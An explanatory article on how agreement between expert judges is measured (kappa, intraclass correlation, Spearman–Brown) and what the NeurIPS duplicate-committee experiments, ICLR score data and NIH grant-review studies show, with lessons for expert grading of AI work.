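# What peer review, essay scoring and clinical chart review teach about expert grading of AI work

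## How agreement between expert judges is measured

Inter-rater agreement is how closely raters' verdicts match when they judge the same work separately. Raters are people who judge work, such as peer reviewers of scientific papers, essay markers and doctors who review colleagues' patient records. They often disagree about complex work, and researchers in peer review, education and medicine have long measured how much.

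Their records are now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because AI evaluation has come to involve the same kind of judging. A program can mark a test that has an answer key, but a long professional document has no key. The tasks in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) come from 44 occupations and take a professional seven hours on average. The researchers considered this work too complex for automatic grading to be the main measure, so they asked experts in each occupation to compare unlabelled pieces of work. The experts weighed structure, style and relevance as well as correctness, and a comparison took them over an hour. *DeliverBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on multi-stage projects, lists APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam among other tests that rely mainly on professional judgment. GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, but that figure is hard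 to interpret without knowing how often they would have agreed by chance.

### Agreement rate and kappa

The agreement rate is the share of cases on which two raters give the same verdict:

agreement rate = cases with the same verdict / all cases

Suppose two graders each mark the same 100 reports pass or fail. They both pass 45, both fail 35, and disagree on the other 20. Their agreement rate is 80%.

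Some of those matches would have happened anyway. The first grader passed 50 reports in all and the second passed 60. Had they handed out the same numbers of passes blindly, both would have passed about 30 reports (0.5 × 0.6 of the total) and both would have failed about 20 (0.5 × 0.4), which makes 50% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, the most common chance-corrected measure, subtracts this:

kappa = (agreement rate − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

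Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60. A kappa of 0 means the judges agree as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree.

Kappa behaves oddly when almost all verdicts are the same. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give an example with these counts:

| | Rater B: pass | Rater B: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: pass** | 90 | 5 | 95 |
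| **Rater A: fail** | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | 95 | 5 | 100 |

If two raters each pass 95 of 100 cases and both pass the same 90, they agree on 90% of cases. Two people who each passed 95% of cases at random would be expected to agree on 90.5% (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is −0.05, slightly worse than chance. If five of the joint passes were joint fails instead, the agreement rate would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.44. With 45 joint passes and 45 joint fails, it would be 0.80.

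Real raters can also agree often and still have a low kappa. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. They agreed 84% of the time on whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, but kappa was 0.04 because nearly every trial had randomised individuals. They agreed 87% of the time on whether a trial was of good or poor quality, where the verdicts were more evenly split, and kappa was 0.74. *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes the problem as common to all measures built like kappa.

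Statisticians have proposed replacements for kappa. Zec and colleagues favour AC1, which gives 0.88 for the randomisation question, while Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer their own B-statistic, which gives about 0.90 for the table above. Both stay close to the raw agreement rate when most cases get the same verdict, which is not always an advantage. In the table, each rater failed five cases, but they never failed the same one. If the grading is meant to catch bad work, kappa's value of −0.05 is the fairer description. An older proposal, which Shankar and Bangdiwala also discuss, is to report agreement on passes and fails separately, which would give about 95% and zero here. At a minimum, a reader needs the agreement rate, kappa and the share of cases in each category.

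### Intraclass correlation

For scores on a scale, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the works:

ICC = variance between works / (variance between works + variance from raters)

*Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019) sets out the standard calculation of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Suppose grader A gives three reports 3, 5 and 7 out of ten, and grader B gives the same reports 5, 7 and 9. The calculation uses variance, which here is the sum of squared distances from the mean divided by one less than the number of values. The reports' average scores are 4, 6 and 8, which have a variance of 4. Multiplying this by the number of graders gives 8. The two scores for each report have a variance of 2. With two graders, the ICC is (8 − 2) / (8 + 2), or 0.6.

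An ICC below 0.5 means raters contribute more variation than the works do. Researchers often regard values above 0.8 or 0.9 as good or excellent, though Liljequist and colleagues add that the acceptable value depends on the use. The same raters will get a lower ICC if the works they grade are close in quality. This effect, known as range restriction, matters for the grant proposals discussed later.

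### Three parts of a score

In the example just given, grader B always scores reports two points higher than grader A, and they rank the reports identically. The consistency ICC ignores such steady differences, so it would be a perfect 1. The absolute-agreement ICC counts them as error and would be lower. The consistency ICC is appropriate if both graders mark every report and only the ranking matters. If some reports go to A and others to B, the absolute-agreement ICC is appropriate, because a report's score depends partly on who graded it. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both whenever raters differ in this way.

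Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, make the separation explicit. They had chaired the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and they modelled about 6,000 review scores from it as a sum:

score = shared quality of the work + severity of the rater + that rater's own opinion of that work

Shared quality is whatever all reviewers would see in a paper. Severity is a reviewer's steady tendency to score high or low. Individual opinion is what remains of the score, for instance when a reviewer thinks a paper is more novel than colleagues do. On the conference's ten-point scale, the fitted variances were 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for severity and 1.27 for individual opinion.

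Organisers can remove severity through recalibration, which uses all of a reviewer's scores to estimate how far that person scores above or below the others, then subtracts the difference. At NeurIPS this could make little difference, because severity made up only about 9% of the total variance. On these figures, single-rater reliability, the ICC of one reviewer's score, was 0.46 before recalibration (1.28 / 2.79) and 0.50 after it (1.28 / 2.55). Half of the variance in recalibrated scores still came from opinions that the other reviewers did not share. No adjustment can remove that part after scoring, because it differs from paper to paper. Organisers can only collect more reviews so that the differences average out.

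Psychologists use other names for these parts. In the book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation between judges system noise, and *Precision in the Face of Noise* gives their equation for it:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise corresponds to severity and pattern noise to individual opinion. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, divide pattern noise into a stable part, which would reappear if the same doctor saw the same case again, and occasion noise, which comes from passing causes such as fatigue. Calling this variation "noise" implies that it is unwanted, and the ICC treats all of it as error. Cortes and Lawrence, however, warn against trying to remove the subjective element from reviewing, because varied errors may be better than errors that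 always fall on the same kind of paper.

### What averaging several raters achieves

Averaging leaves the variance of shared quality untouched and divides the rest by the number of raters. Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, show how this leads to the Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

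Here r is single-rater reliability, k is the number of raters and R is averaged reliability, the ICC of their mean score.

| Single-rater reliability (r) | 1 rater | 3 raters | 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

Ten raters with a single-rater reliability (r) of 0.2 are less reliable together than three raters with r = 0.5. Values as low as 0.2 do occur in practice. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), fifteen experts rated simulated counselling sessions conducted by AI. For one of the qualities they scored, single-rater reliability was 0.20 and the reliability of the fifteen-expert average was 0.79. For another, the figures were 0.03 and 0.30, so even the average was mostly noise. A report that gives only the reliability of the average can hide how unreliable each expert's scores are.

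Researchers can also use the formula to calculate how many raters a study needs. *PainterBench* (2026), a test in which people rate drawings by language models, set a target of 0.75 for averaged reliability, which requires 3(1 − r)/r raters, rounded up. This gives three raters at r = 0.5 and twelve at r = 0.2. A target of 0.90 requires three times as many, or nine and 36. *SCRIBE* (2026), a semantics study, calculated that reaching 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item when people rated items out of context and 25 to 29 when they rated them in context. It also checked the calculation by correlating the average ratings of two separate groups of four raters and applying the formula to the result. The reliability this gave was within 0.005 of the estimate from the ICC.

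All this assumes that graders' errors are independent, meaning that one grader's error doesn't help predict another's. The assumption fails if graders discuss the reports or share a bias. Suppose that a fifth of the variance in each grader's score reflects quality, a fifth reflects a preference for long reports that all the graders share, and three fifths is specific to that grader. Any two graders' scores will then correlate at 0.4, because the shared preference raises the correlation just as quality does. The formula gives the mean score of ten such graders a reliability of 0.87, but quality accounts for only 43% of the variance in that mean, because averaging doesn't reduce the effect of the shared preference.

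Agreement between raters can rise considerably after they see one another's scores. In SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles, three experts rated the summaries in two rounds and could see one another's first-round scores in the second. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports that their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure related to kappa, rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. The alpha values don't show whether the experts corrected real slips or moved towards their colleagues' scores merely because they had seen them.

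### Reliability and validity

Scores are reliable if they are consistent across raters, and valid if they measure what their users want to know. In an example from Cortes and Lawrence, two committees that accept papers according to the number of references would agree with each other and both be wrong.

Researchers measure reliability far more often than validity because it requires only the scores. Bartoš and Martinková point out that a direct test of validity needs a "gold standard", such as the later success of the people or projects selected, which may be years away or disputed. Reliability also limits validity, because under the usual assumptions a score's correlation with true quality cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. That limit is 0.45 for one rater with r = 0.2 and 0.85 for the average of ten such raters. Bartoš and Martinková use the reliability of the averaged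 scores and the share of applicants selected to calculate how many of those selected do not belong among the best. They treat the result as a minimum, because any lack of validity adds further mistakes.

High reliability does not guarantee validity, as SummEval also shows. Five crowdworkers rated the same summaries as the three experts on the same four qualities. For coherence, averaged reliability was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, both acceptable by the usual conventions. But Narayanan found almost no correlation between the two panels' average scores (0.006 to 0.072, depending on the quality). The experts' scores varied with the system that had written the summary, while the crowdworkers' scores varied with the source news article and did not detectably vary with the system, which made them useless for ranking systems. Narayanan concludes only that one panel cannot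 stand in for the other, and leaves open which of them, if either, was right. The cause is also unclear, since the panels differed in procedure as well as expertise.

### Noise audits

An organisation can measure how reliable its own judges are with a noise audit, in which it sends the same case to several raters who do not know of each other and compares their answers. Nobody needs to know the correct answer. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes an investment firm that asked each of its analysts to value the same company from its accounts. Any two valuations differed by 44% on average, and the firm's leaders had no idea the gap was so large. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports a similar surprise at an insurance company, where underwriters' prices for identical policies differed by a median of 55%. When asked how much experts' judgments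 vary, 828 senior executives from various industries had given a median answer of 10%. Converting these percentages into an ICC requires knowing how much the cases themselves differ.

A noise audit requires raters not to know one another's judgments. Kahneman says in the same interview that a case conference could serve as a noise audit, but that usually one person prepares the case and the others converge on that person's view. Ordinary work rarely reveals the disagreement either, because most cases go to one rater or to several who confer. The duplicate reviews at NeurIPS in 2014 were effectively a noise audit.

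Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) applied the method to AI evaluation in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*. Most such benchmarks have a single set of human-supplied answers, so the researchers had to collect new labels from several people per question. Even when judging whether simple statements such as "He drinks milk" were plausible, the labellers disagreed enough to change ChatGPT's measured performance by more than 4%. On another benchmark, the noise changed estimates of human performance by almost 10%.

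## Two committees reviewing the same papers at NeurIPS

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS tested the consistency of its reviewing by sending about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees, each of which decided independently which to accept. Most research on peer review compares individual reviewers' scores, but these experiments compared final decisions, which the committees made after authors had replied to criticism and reviewers had discussed the papers.

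### How the experiments worked

At NeurIPS, a senior researcher called an area chair oversees the review of each paper. In 2014, at least three reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 10, and its authors then wrote a reply, called a rebuttal. The area chairs made the final decisions in video calls with the two program chairs, Cortes and Lawrence.

Cortes and Lawrence picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random. They formed two committees, splitting the reviewers at random and the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Each committee took all 170 papers through the whole review process. Authors knew about the experiment because they had to write two rebuttals. Reviewers did not know which papers were duplicates, but area chairs did, and Cortes and Lawrence could not rule out that area chairs were slightly more generous to those papers. The conference accepted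 a paper if either committee wanted it. Four papers dropped out, which left 166.

By 2021 submissions had grown more than fivefold, and the organisers wanted to know whether decisions had become less consistent. The program chairs again chose 10% of papers at random, gave each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and divided these people at random between two copies of the paper (NeurIPS blog, 2021). The two committees did not communicate, and authors answered each set of reviews separately. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) gives the full analysis, which covers 882 papers.

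### What the committees decided

In 2014 the committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of the 166 papers:

| 2014 | Committee 1: accept | Committee 1: reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2: accept** | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| **Committee 2: reject** | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| **Total** | 43 | 123 | 166 |

That is 25.9%. The main text of Cortes and Lawrence's paper gives 25.0%, which Beygelzimer and colleagues correct. In 2021 the committees reached opposite decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%:

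| 2021 | First committee: accept | First committee: reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second committee: accept** | 99 | 96 | 195 |
| **Second committee: reject** | 107 | 580 | 687 |
| **Total** | 206 | 676 | 882 |

If each committee had accepted as many papers as it actually did, but at random, the two would have disagreed on 38.7% of the papers they both reviewed in 2014 and 35.1% in 2021. Kappa was therefore 0.33 in 2014 and 0.34 in 2021. The 2021 kappa is slightly too high because the 580 joint rejections include 118 withdrawn papers, which could not produce a disagreement. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) leaves them out and gets a disagreement rate of 26.6% and a kappa of 0.31.

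A disagreement rate of 23% may sound modest, but it means that about half of the accepted papers would change if a different committee made the decisions. Each committee in 2021 accepted about 200 papers. There were also about 200 papers on which they disagreed, and roughly half of these were on each committee's list. So about 100 of the 200 papers on either list were ones that the other committee had rejected. In general:

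share of accepted papers that would change = disagreement rate / (2 × acceptance rate)

In 2021, the share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected was 0.230 / (2 × 0.227), or 50.6%. With random selection, it would have been 77%. Rejections were much more stable, since each committee accepted only about 15% of the papers the other rejected. Both committees had to reject more than three quarters of the papers, and they agreed on most of those.

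People had expected roughly this much disagreement but were still surprised by it. Before Cortes and Lawrence announced the 2014 result, they asked users of a forecasting website what share of decisions would be inconsistent, and the median answer was around 30%. Cortes had guessed 25% and Lawrence 20%. The debate that followed was mostly about another way of stating the result, that half of the accepted papers would have been different.

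The 2014 estimate of about half is imprecise because each committee accepted only about 40 papers in the experiment. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would also accept between 38% and 64% of the accepted papers. For 2021, Huang calculates a range of 43% to 55%. The two experiments show no sign that reviewing became more arbitrary as the conference grew, but they could have missed a change of several percentage points.

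### More selective decisions

NeurIPS chooses a small number of accepted papers for talks, called orals and spotlights. Of the papers that both committees reviewed in 2021, one committee chose 29 for talks and the other chose 25, with only three in common. On average, 88.8% of one committee's choices were not among the other's. The committees still agreed on 94.6% of the papers, because both left out nearly all of them. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.08.

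Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. A paper needs a higher score to pass a stricter cut-off, and the highest scores usually owe something to sympathetic reviewers as well as to quality. A second committee's reviewers would probably be less sympathetic to the same paper. In 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.586. If scores follow a bell curve, committees with that correlation should share about 51% of their choices when each accepts the top 23% of papers, and about 25% when each accepts the top 3%. The first figure is close to what happened. The second is higher than the actual 11%, but that result rests on three shared papers, which are too few to show whether something besides noisy scores contributed to the difference.

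### Why the committees disagreed

In Cortes and Lawrence's model of the 2014 scores, individual opinion accounts for half of the variance that remains once reviewer severity is removed. They suggest that opinions differed partly because the scoring form asked for a single number to cover a paper's soundness, clarity, originality and significance. Reviewers who saw the same strengths and faults could still give different scores if they weighed these qualities differently. Cortes and Lawrence recommend scoring such qualities separately and letting the program committee decide how to combine them.

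Cortes and Lawrence simulated a conference to check whether opinion alone could explain the inconsistent decisions. Each simulated paper received three scores, made up in equal parts of shared quality and individual opinion, and the conference accepted the top 23% by average score. A second set of reviewers would have accepted 61% to 63% of those accepted papers. The real figure was about 50%. Cortes and Lawrence attribute the gap to the small sample, which has a standard error of about eight percentage points, and to the simplicity of the simulation.

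A further reason is probably that individual reviewers agree less than Cortes and Lawrence's model predicts. The model predicts a correlation of 0.50 between two single reviewers, which should rise to 0.75 when each committee averages three scores, by the Spearman–Brown formula. In 2014 the committees' average scores correlated at only 0.55, which Cortes and Lawrence take as consistent with the 0.50 for single reviewers. Working backwards from 0.55, the formula gives a single-reviewer reliability of 0.29. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) uses a noise level for NeurIPS that amounts to the same figure. For 2021, Huang obtains 0.26 if papers had four reviewers on each committee, as most seem to have had, and 0.32 if they had three.

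The difference between 0.50 and 0.29 probably arises because reviewers on the same committee are not fully independent. They read one another's reviews and discuss the paper, and their scores move together. A model fitted to those scores attributes this agreement to the paper's quality, although the other committee did not share it. The 0.29 figure comes from reviewers who had no contact, so it is the better guide to how far a new reviewer would agree with an old one.

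Studies of peer review elsewhere have found similar levels of agreement. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) cites Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel's meta-analysis of 48 studies of journal reviewing, which found a mean reliability of 0.34. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers across 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in several fields. Two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If scores follow a bell curve and ties are ignored, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 between two reviewers' scores.

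Committees also disagree because area chairs do not simply accept the papers with the highest average scores. When Huang simulated two committees with four reviewers each and a fixed rule for turning scores into decisions, the committees disagreed on 21.9% of papers. Allowing each area chair some independent discretion raised this to 25.7%, close to the 26.6% observed at NeurIPS in 2021. Huang treats 25.7% as an upper limit for the effect of discretion, since the simulation assumes that everything not explained by the scores is chance.

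### Whether the scores predicted later citations

Committees can agree and still be wrong, so the experiments could not show how good the decisions were. Cortes and Lawrence had no independent record of which papers deserved acceptance, but by 2021 they could see how often other researchers had cited each paper. They used the logarithm of each count so that a few very famous papers would not dominate the result.

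Among the 414 papers that the conference accepted, average review scores had no detectable relation to citations (a correlation of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Reviewers' judgments of whether a paper could have a major impact correlated slightly better with citations, at 0.16. Reviewers' stated confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, at 0.25. The two committees' confidence scores correlated at 0.39, so confidence depended partly on the paper. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and also attract more citations.

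Cortes and Lawrence then searched for the 1,264 rejected papers and found 680, of which 427 had appeared in other conferences or journals. Among the 680, scores correlated only weakly with citations (0.22). They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. However, the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

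Range restriction explains some of this contrast, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores. Citations are also an imperfect test, because they don't measure use in industry or public policy. The reviewer instructions treated impact as separate from quality, so accepting a technically sound paper that gets few citations is not necessarily a mistake. Still, the result is evidence against using small score differences among accepted papers to predict which will be influential.

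The fate of rejected papers best illustrates Cortes and Lawrence's case for varied errors. If all reviewers share a misconception about some kind of paper, such papers will fail everywhere. If only some reviewers hold it, the authors can try again, as many did in 2014, when 72 of the rejected papers went on to the AAAI conference and 57 to AISTATS. This argument is easier for a field to accept than for an individual, because a researcher with only two or three papers may lose a job over one unlucky rejection. Cortes and Lawrence therefore warn against judging people by how many papers they have at leading conferences.

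The same distinction matters when language models review papers. *APRES* (2026), a system that uses them to evaluate and revise papers, repeated the NeurIPS comparison with committees of models and found them more consistent than human committees. Agreement was especially high between closely related models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro. Related models are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the papers they favour are better. Human reviewers also use language models, and *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) tested the effect of this in a randomised trial at another conference, ICML.

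### What discussion changed

Reviewers who discuss a paper usually end up with closer scores. If that is because they have learned something true about the paper, then two committees that discuss it separately should also move closer to each other. In 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely rose, from 0.575 before rebuttal and discussion to 0.586 afterwards.

The experiment may have hidden some improvement. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that some authors put much more effort into answering the reviews of whichever copy seemed more likely to succeed. That would have pushed the two copies' scores apart, but nobody knows by how much. In 2014, the correlation between committees fell as late reviews came in and recovered during discussion, though Cortes and Lawrence caution that chance could explain both changes.

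More detailed evidence comes from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, which publishes the scores of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Arbuzov and colleagues compared scores before and after discussion at the 2024 and 2025 conferences. For papers that authors did not withdraw, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper roughly doubled after discussion, from 0.15 to 0.33 in 2025.

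In 2025 reviewers raised 30% of scores and lowered 1.5%. Most of the scores they raised had been below those of the other reviewers. They raised about half of the scores that were more than 2.5 points below the average of the others, but lowered only one in twenty of the scores that were as far above. When a paper had a single low score, the conference accepted it 53% of the time if the reviewer raised that score and 19% of the time if the reviewer left it unchanged. The records do not show whether the new score influenced the decision or followed it.

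Arbuzov and colleagues then asked what would happen if reviewers changed their scores in the same ways without learning anything new. They simulated a conference where they knew each paper's quality, defined as whatever independent reviewers would agree on. For each simulated first-round score, they copied the final score from a real review that had started at the same score and about as far from the other reviewers' scores. They then accepted the top 32% of papers by average score, once using the first-round scores and once using the final ones, and counted a choice as correct if the paper was in the top 32% by quality.

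| | First round | Simulated changes | Actual final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation between two reviews, 2024** | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| **Correlation between two reviews, 2025** | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| **Accepted papers that were correct choices, 2024** | 62.8% | 59.6% | unknown |
| **Accepted papers that were correct choices, 2025** | 61.3% | 57.7% | unknown |

In the simulation, raising low scores to match the others increased agreement but made the choices worse, because it threw away some of the evidence those low scores provided. About a third of the papers that the changes brought in were correct choices, compared with half of the papers they pushed out.

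The simulation does not prove that discussion at ICLR did harm, because it leaves out new information by design, and real rebuttals can correct a reviewer's mistake. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study of the same conferences in which reviewers raised 27.0% of scores when authors had replied and 2.7% when they had not, so the replies may well have persuaded people. The simulated changes also produced only about three fifths of the real increase in agreement. But they show that scores can converge, making a process look more reliable, while its decisions get worse. The small change between committees at NeurIPS is some evidence that real discussion works partly in this way. Researchers have also studied this question in grant panels.

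### Whether reviewing has become noisier since 2021

No conference has published a comparable experiment since 2021, while submissions have kept growing. ICLR received 489 submissions in 2017 and 11,663 in 2025, and more than 40,000 papers had public first-round scores for its 2027 conference. Two studies from late 2026 use ICLR's public scores to estimate what a second committee would have decided. Huang finds no reliable trend between 2017 and 2025, but Arbuzov and colleagues find that first-round reviews have become less informative every year since 2023.

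Both studies model a score as a paper's quality plus a reviewer's error, recorded on a coarse scale, and estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from differences in paper quality. Huang's data contain only final scores, given after discussion, while Arbuzov and colleagues mainly use scores given before it. The second and third columns below give the estimated correlation between two reviews of the same paper. The last column gives the share of accepted papers that a second set of reviewers would also accept if ICLR decided on first-round scores alone.

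| ICLR conference | First-round scores (Arbuzov and colleagues) | Final scores (Huang) | Papers accepted again (Arbuzov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2023** | 0.27 | 0.43 | 56% |
| **2024** | 0.23 | 0.41 | 54% |
| **2025** | 0.22 | 0.43 | 54% |
| **2026** | 0.20 | – | 52% |
| **2027** | 0.19 | – | 47% |

When Arbuzov and colleagues fitted their own model to final scores, they got almost the same values as Huang and also found no trend. The decline is in the first-round scores, and discussion hides it.

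First-round scores for the same paper differed slightly less in 2025 than in 2023, which suggests that reviewers did not become more careless. But the variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49. Scores of 8, meaning a clear accept, fell from 12.0% of all scores to 7.8%, and more papers were close to the acceptance threshold. This narrowing is range restriction across a whole conference. The scores cannot show whether there were proportionally fewer outstanding papers or whether reviewers had become reluctant to give high marks.

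The drop in 2027 has a different cause. ICLR replaced its six-level scale with a four-level one, and the number of reviews per paper fell from nearly four to about three. In the simulation, the share of accepted papers that were correct choices fell from 63.9% to 58.5%, and these two changes account for 4.7 of the 5.4 percentage points lost. With three reviews on four levels, a fifth of all papers tied at the cut-off score. Some of the loss may be temporary, because the scores date from 6 November 2026, early in the discussion period, and more reviews may have arrived since. Restoring the earlier number of reviews would take about 33,000 more, or some fifty working years of reviewing, and would recover less than half of the loss.

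Withdrawn papers complicate comparisons over time. Authors often withdraw after seeing low scores, and by 2025 they withdrew about a quarter of ICLR's papers. Any two committees would reject most of these papers, so leaving them out makes the remaining decisions look more contentious, and this effect grows as withdrawals rise. With the number of reviewers held at two, Huang's estimate of disagreement rises by 0.62 percentage points a year among papers that received a decision. Including withdrawn papers reduces the increase to 0.21 points a year, which is not distinguishable from zero. Arbuzov and colleagues include withdrawn papers wherever they have scores for them, so withdrawals do not explain the decline they find. Leaving those papers out would have made first-round reviews in 2025 look much noisier still.

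Which scores are more useful depends on the question. ICLR makes its decisions after discussion, so final scores are closer to the decisions authors receive. Huang estimates that two full committees would disagree on 20% to 25% of decisions, depending on the year, which is similar to the disagreement at NeurIPS. But final scores also include agreement that reviewers reached through discussion, which a second committee might not share. Huang's method shows signs of this problem. With four reviewers per paper, it predicts less disagreement than the NeurIPS committees had in 2021 and a higher correlation between their average scores (0.67 instead of 0.59). With three reviewers, both predictions are consistent with the experiment.

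First-round scores are the better measure of how much reviewers agree when they work alone. But Arbuzov and colleagues had to simulate a conference without rebuttals or discussion, so they couldn't measure how many first-round errors those stages correct. They propose that ICLR repeat the NeurIPS experiment, with two committees taking the same papers through the entire process.

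## Grant reviewers scoring the same proposals

Unlike conference reviewers, grant reviewers judge research that hasn't been done yet. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers score and criticise 25 proposals submitted to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research. They found no agreement about which proposals were better, and concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. The proposals were all fairly strong, and that alone can make reviewers look much less reliable than they are. Even so, other researchers have since cited the result as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

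### Where agreement broke down

In their written critiques, the reviewers did not agree on a proposal's strengths and weaknesses. They also had no common way of turning a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. One reviewer might list four weaknesses and give a proposal a 2, while another might list four and give it a 5.

Under NIH's *scoring system and procedure*, reviewers score proposals from 1 (essentially no weaknesses) to 9 (serious weaknesses and very few strengths). Each number also has an adjective, but Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) point out in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’* that NIH leaves reviewers to decide what separates an "exceptional" proposal from an "outstanding" one.

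Elizabeth Pier, who led the analysis, says in Hamilton's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018) that each reviewer was internally very consistent. If some reviewers score the same number of weaknesses more harshly than others do, a funder could in principle correct for that by recalibrating the scores. But the 43 reviewers gave only 83 scores, about two each, which is too few to estimate how harsh any reviewer was. Recalibration also can't help when reviewers see different weaknesses.

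### Range restriction

NIH does not release unsuccessful proposals, so the researchers had to ask grant winners for copies of their proposals. Sixteen of the 25 proposals had won funding on the first attempt. The other nine were the original versions of proposals that NIH rejected at first and funded after revision.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, explain that range restriction can bring the ICC of such similar proposals close to zero, however careful the reviewers are. In this example the reviewers' errors always have a variance of 2, and only the spread of quality changes:

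| Standard deviation of quality | Variance between proposals | Variance from reviewers | Single-rater reliability | Reliability of three-reviewer average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 point** | 1.00 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| **½ point** | 0.25 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| **¼ point** | 0.06 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

If the errors follow a bell curve, two reviewers of the same proposal differ by 1.6 points on average in every row. The reviewers are equally accurate throughout, but their reliability falls from 0.33 to 0.03.

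Erosheva and colleagues then examined two sets of real scores that covered the full range of submissions: a random sample of 2,076 NIH proposals, and 72 proposals reviewed for the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), which organises scientific reviews. A single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.34 for NIH and 0.37 for AIBS. Averaging three reviewers' scores raised the reliability to 0.61 for NIH and 0.64 for AIBS.

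When reliability was recalculated using only the proposals with the best average scores, the estimate was zero for both funders if less than about 70% of all proposals remained. When only the worst proposals were used, the estimate began to rise once the set included more than 40% to 45% of all proposals. Reviewers were therefore better at telling weak proposals apart than strong ones.

Having few reviewers per proposal can also distort the reliability estimate. The usual statistical method gives exactly zero whenever the proposals' average scores differ no more than reviewers' disagreements would produce by chance. In one example, Erosheva and colleagues take 55 strong proposals with three reviews each and a true single-rater reliability of about 0.04. The estimate is zero if the variation between proposals falls just one standard deviation below its expected value. A Bayesian method, which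 averages over the plausible values instead of choosing the most likely one, gives a small positive number.

The test on real scores probably exaggerates the effect of range restriction, because it ranks proposals by the same scores it uses to calculate reliability. Proposals with similar averages look alike on those scores even if their quality differs. NIH had originally judged the 25 proposals on other reviewers' scores, so range restriction should have lowered their reliability less. Suppose that quality and errors follow bell curves, that single-rater reliability is 0.34, and that three earlier reviewers picked the top 18% of proposals, which is roughly where Erosheva and colleagues place the 25. Reliability among new reviewers would then be about 0.21, which is above the 95% confidence interval for the 25 proposals (0 to 0.14). The real fall could be larger, since reviewers distinguish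 strong proposals less well than weak ones. But nine of the 25 were versions that NIH had rejected, which should have made the set easier to rank. Range restriction therefore probably explains much of the low result, but perhaps not all of it.

Low agreement about strong proposals still matters to a funder that has removed the weak ones and must choose among the rest. Erosheva and colleagues object that reviewers were told to score each proposal against everything that might be submitted, so only reliability over that whole range is meaningful. Reviewers might make finer distinctions if a funder asked them to compare only the strong proposals. There is little sign of this in current practice, because reviewers mostly keep their first scores when a panel meets, and the other members follow those scores closely. The article suggests funders try a different method for the final choice, such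 as comparing proposals directly.

Where the funding line falls also affects how often reviewers seem to agree. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* applied a hypothetical funding line at 2.0 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether 81% to 82% of the poorer proposals were fundable, but on only 33% to 35% of the top ones. Yet their scores differed by more points on the poorer proposals. They agreed more often on whether those were fundable mainly because scores of 3 and 4 both mean rejection, while scores of 1 and 2 fall on opposite sides of the line.

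### Studies with a wider range of quality

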